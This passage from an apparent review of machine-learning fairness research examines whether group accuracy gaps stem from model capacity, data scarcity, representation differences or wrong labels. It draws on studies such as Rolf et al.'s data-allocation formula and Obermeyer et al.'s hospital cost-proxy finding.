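If scarce data were the main cause of gaps between groups, giving each group equal numbers should close most of them. Bell and Sagun's experiments with balanced data are evidence against this. To measure how much a shared model widens a gap, Bell and Sagun calculated

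amplification = gap under a shared model / gap when each group has its own model.

An 18-layer network had an amplification of 1.19 across 30 pairs of artificial groups, so sharing a network widened the gap by about a fifth. A much smaller network had an amplification of 0.84, but it was inaccurate for everyone. Widening the 18-layer network brought amplification down to nearly 1. More capacity therefore helped, even though the original 18-layer network had eventually fitted all its training examples in the task that Bell and Sagun examined most closely.

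The researchers equalised the number of face photographs and the distribution of ages across racial groups, then trained the same kind of network to estimate age. It did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than separate models would have produced. Gaps involving faces labelled white were narrower than expected.

Adding more Black faces, until the group had about 1.6 times as many images as the others, narrowed the gap. Showing the network the existing images twice as often also helped, but less. A group that is harder for a model may therefore need more than an equal share of the images.

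Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, developed a formula for how many examples each group needs. They describe a group's error as

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The values σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, and p and q determine how quickly errors fall. If groups share slopes but have different starting levels, for example, everyone's data help to estimate the slopes, while only the group's own data help to estimate its starting level.

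If σ is the same for both groups, p = 1 and the minority makes up a tenth of the population, the formula gives the lowest average error when the training set is 25% minority. An extra minority example reduces the minority's error more than an extra majority example reduces the majority's, so even a developer who cares only about average error should collect more than a proportionate share of examples from the minority.

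Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five data sets by changing each group's share while keeping the total fixed. Average error changed little across a wide middle range of shares, but each group's error could vary considerably. A developer could often shift data towards the worse-served group without raising average error much. Reweighting and training to reduce the worst group's error helped most when a group's share was tiny, but they helped less than collecting a good mixture of data.

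How much a group's error depended on its own number of examples varied by task. For pictures of animals and vehicles, error depended almost entirely on the group's own count. The part of the error that more data could remove was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that count, so halving that part would take four times as many examples. For women in the census data, each doubling of their own count reduced that part of the error by only about 1%.

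The census data also determine the formula only weakly. The best fit gave an error floor of zero for women and 16% for men. The women's curve drops by only 1% with each doubling of the data, so in practice more data would never bring their error near zero, despite the fitted floor.

Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into individual parameters, and one of their experiments shows why. They used a small sample of book reviews to choose the mixture of history and fantasy reviews to collect next. On average, this mixture gave a lower worst-group error than an equal or proportionate split. But when they repeated the process with ten different starting samples, planning to collect 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

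### When a group's share matters

Adding training examples from a group does not always make a model more accurate for that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* found that a model for reading chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether its further training included only them or none of them. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none of them. A group's size in the original training data, the model's initial accuracy on it and its mix of correct labels did not reliably predict whether more examples would help.

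The researchers propose that the important factor is how differently the model represents the groups internally. They compare examples that have the same right answer and measure the distance between the groups on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). They prove that if this distance is at most ε, changing the groups' shares in the further training can change a group's accuracy by at most

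2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

In one test, a network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The distance between digits above and below five was 0.17, and the distance between red and green digits was about half that. Changing the share of high and low digits affected accuracy sharply, while changing the share of red and green digits had almost no effect. This difference does not follow from the theorem alone, which allows changes of up to about 34 points for the digits and 17 for the colours. Distance and sensitivity were also correlated in the three real data sets, which is better evidence.

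In two large models for chest X-rays, balancing the data by type of X-ray raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. The researchers caution that groupings such as white and non-white are coarse and may hide differences within them. If extra examples from a group don't narrow its accuracy gap, underfitting, noise and wrong labels remain possible causes.

### The wrong target

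All of these methods compare predictions with recorded answers, so they cannot detect problems in the answers themselves. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis.

The best-known example of a wrong label comes from a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that it predicted future health costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had received less care for the same level of illness, so their costs were lower, and at any given risk score they were sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

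A richer model would have predicted costs more accurately but would not have fixed the problem. Training and test errors would not have revealed it, because the system predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the system's scores with patients' chronic illnesses rather than their costs.

Wrong labels can also harm people whose own labels are right. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* reports that, in one set of chest X-rays, deliberately labelling some sick patients of one sex as healthy also lowered accuracy for the other sex. The researchers think the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer examples for each rule.

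### How often underfitting is the main cause

Nobody seems to have counted how often underfitting is the main cause of a gap between groups. In the real tasks they examined, the studies in this section point to other main causes, namely too few reviews of women's books, credit files with little information, unpredictable incomes and the wrong prediction target in health care. The cases closest to underfitting come from Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose separate models for clinical records lowered overall error in five of six data sets.

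These studies are a small and uneven sample. Most used tables of records, where a simple model often does almost as well as a complex one, and the researchers had usually tuned their models for accuracy before measuring the accuracy gap between groups. Tuning tends to remove underfitting that affects the majority. We can therefore conclude little from these studies about systems whose designers had to limit capacity, for example to fit a model onto a phone or let a doctor calculate a score by hand.

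*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and He, 2023) separates discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination caused by decisions made during development. It estimates the first by calculating how accurate a model could be under a fairness requirement if its developer knew the population perfectly. On standard tabular datasets, the best existing methods were effective at removing the part due to development. More room for improvement remained when records had missing values, which fits the results on thin credit files. The study does not separate underfitting from scarce data, because it counts both in the part due to development.

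Error rates can differ between groups even when a model is as good as possible for each one. Suppose the true risk of a disease is either 5% or 95% for everyone in one group, and either 40% or 60% for everyone in another. The best yes-or-no predictions are wrong for 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows more generally that when predictions are the best possible for each group, differences in the spread of true risk explain any remaining gap. Comparing error rates without considering that spread can therefore make a good model look faulty. Blattner and Nelson allowed for such differences in risk in their market model and still found credit scores to be noisier for disadvantaged applicants.

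When the causes of a gap interact, the share attributed to each also depends on the order in which they are addressed. Suppose a small model trained on few examples gets 20% of a minority wrong. Enlarging the model alone reduces this to 18%, adding examples alone also reduces it to 18%, and doing both reduces it to 8%. A researcher who enlarges the model first attributes 2 points of the improvement to capacity and 10 to data, while one who adds examples first attributes 2 to data and 10 to capacity. Fuster and colleagues divided the effect of machine learning between closer fit and inferred traits, and reported that the order changed the sizes of the shares but not their overall conclusions. Testing all four combinations avoids the problem, but few studies of real systems vary both the model and the data.
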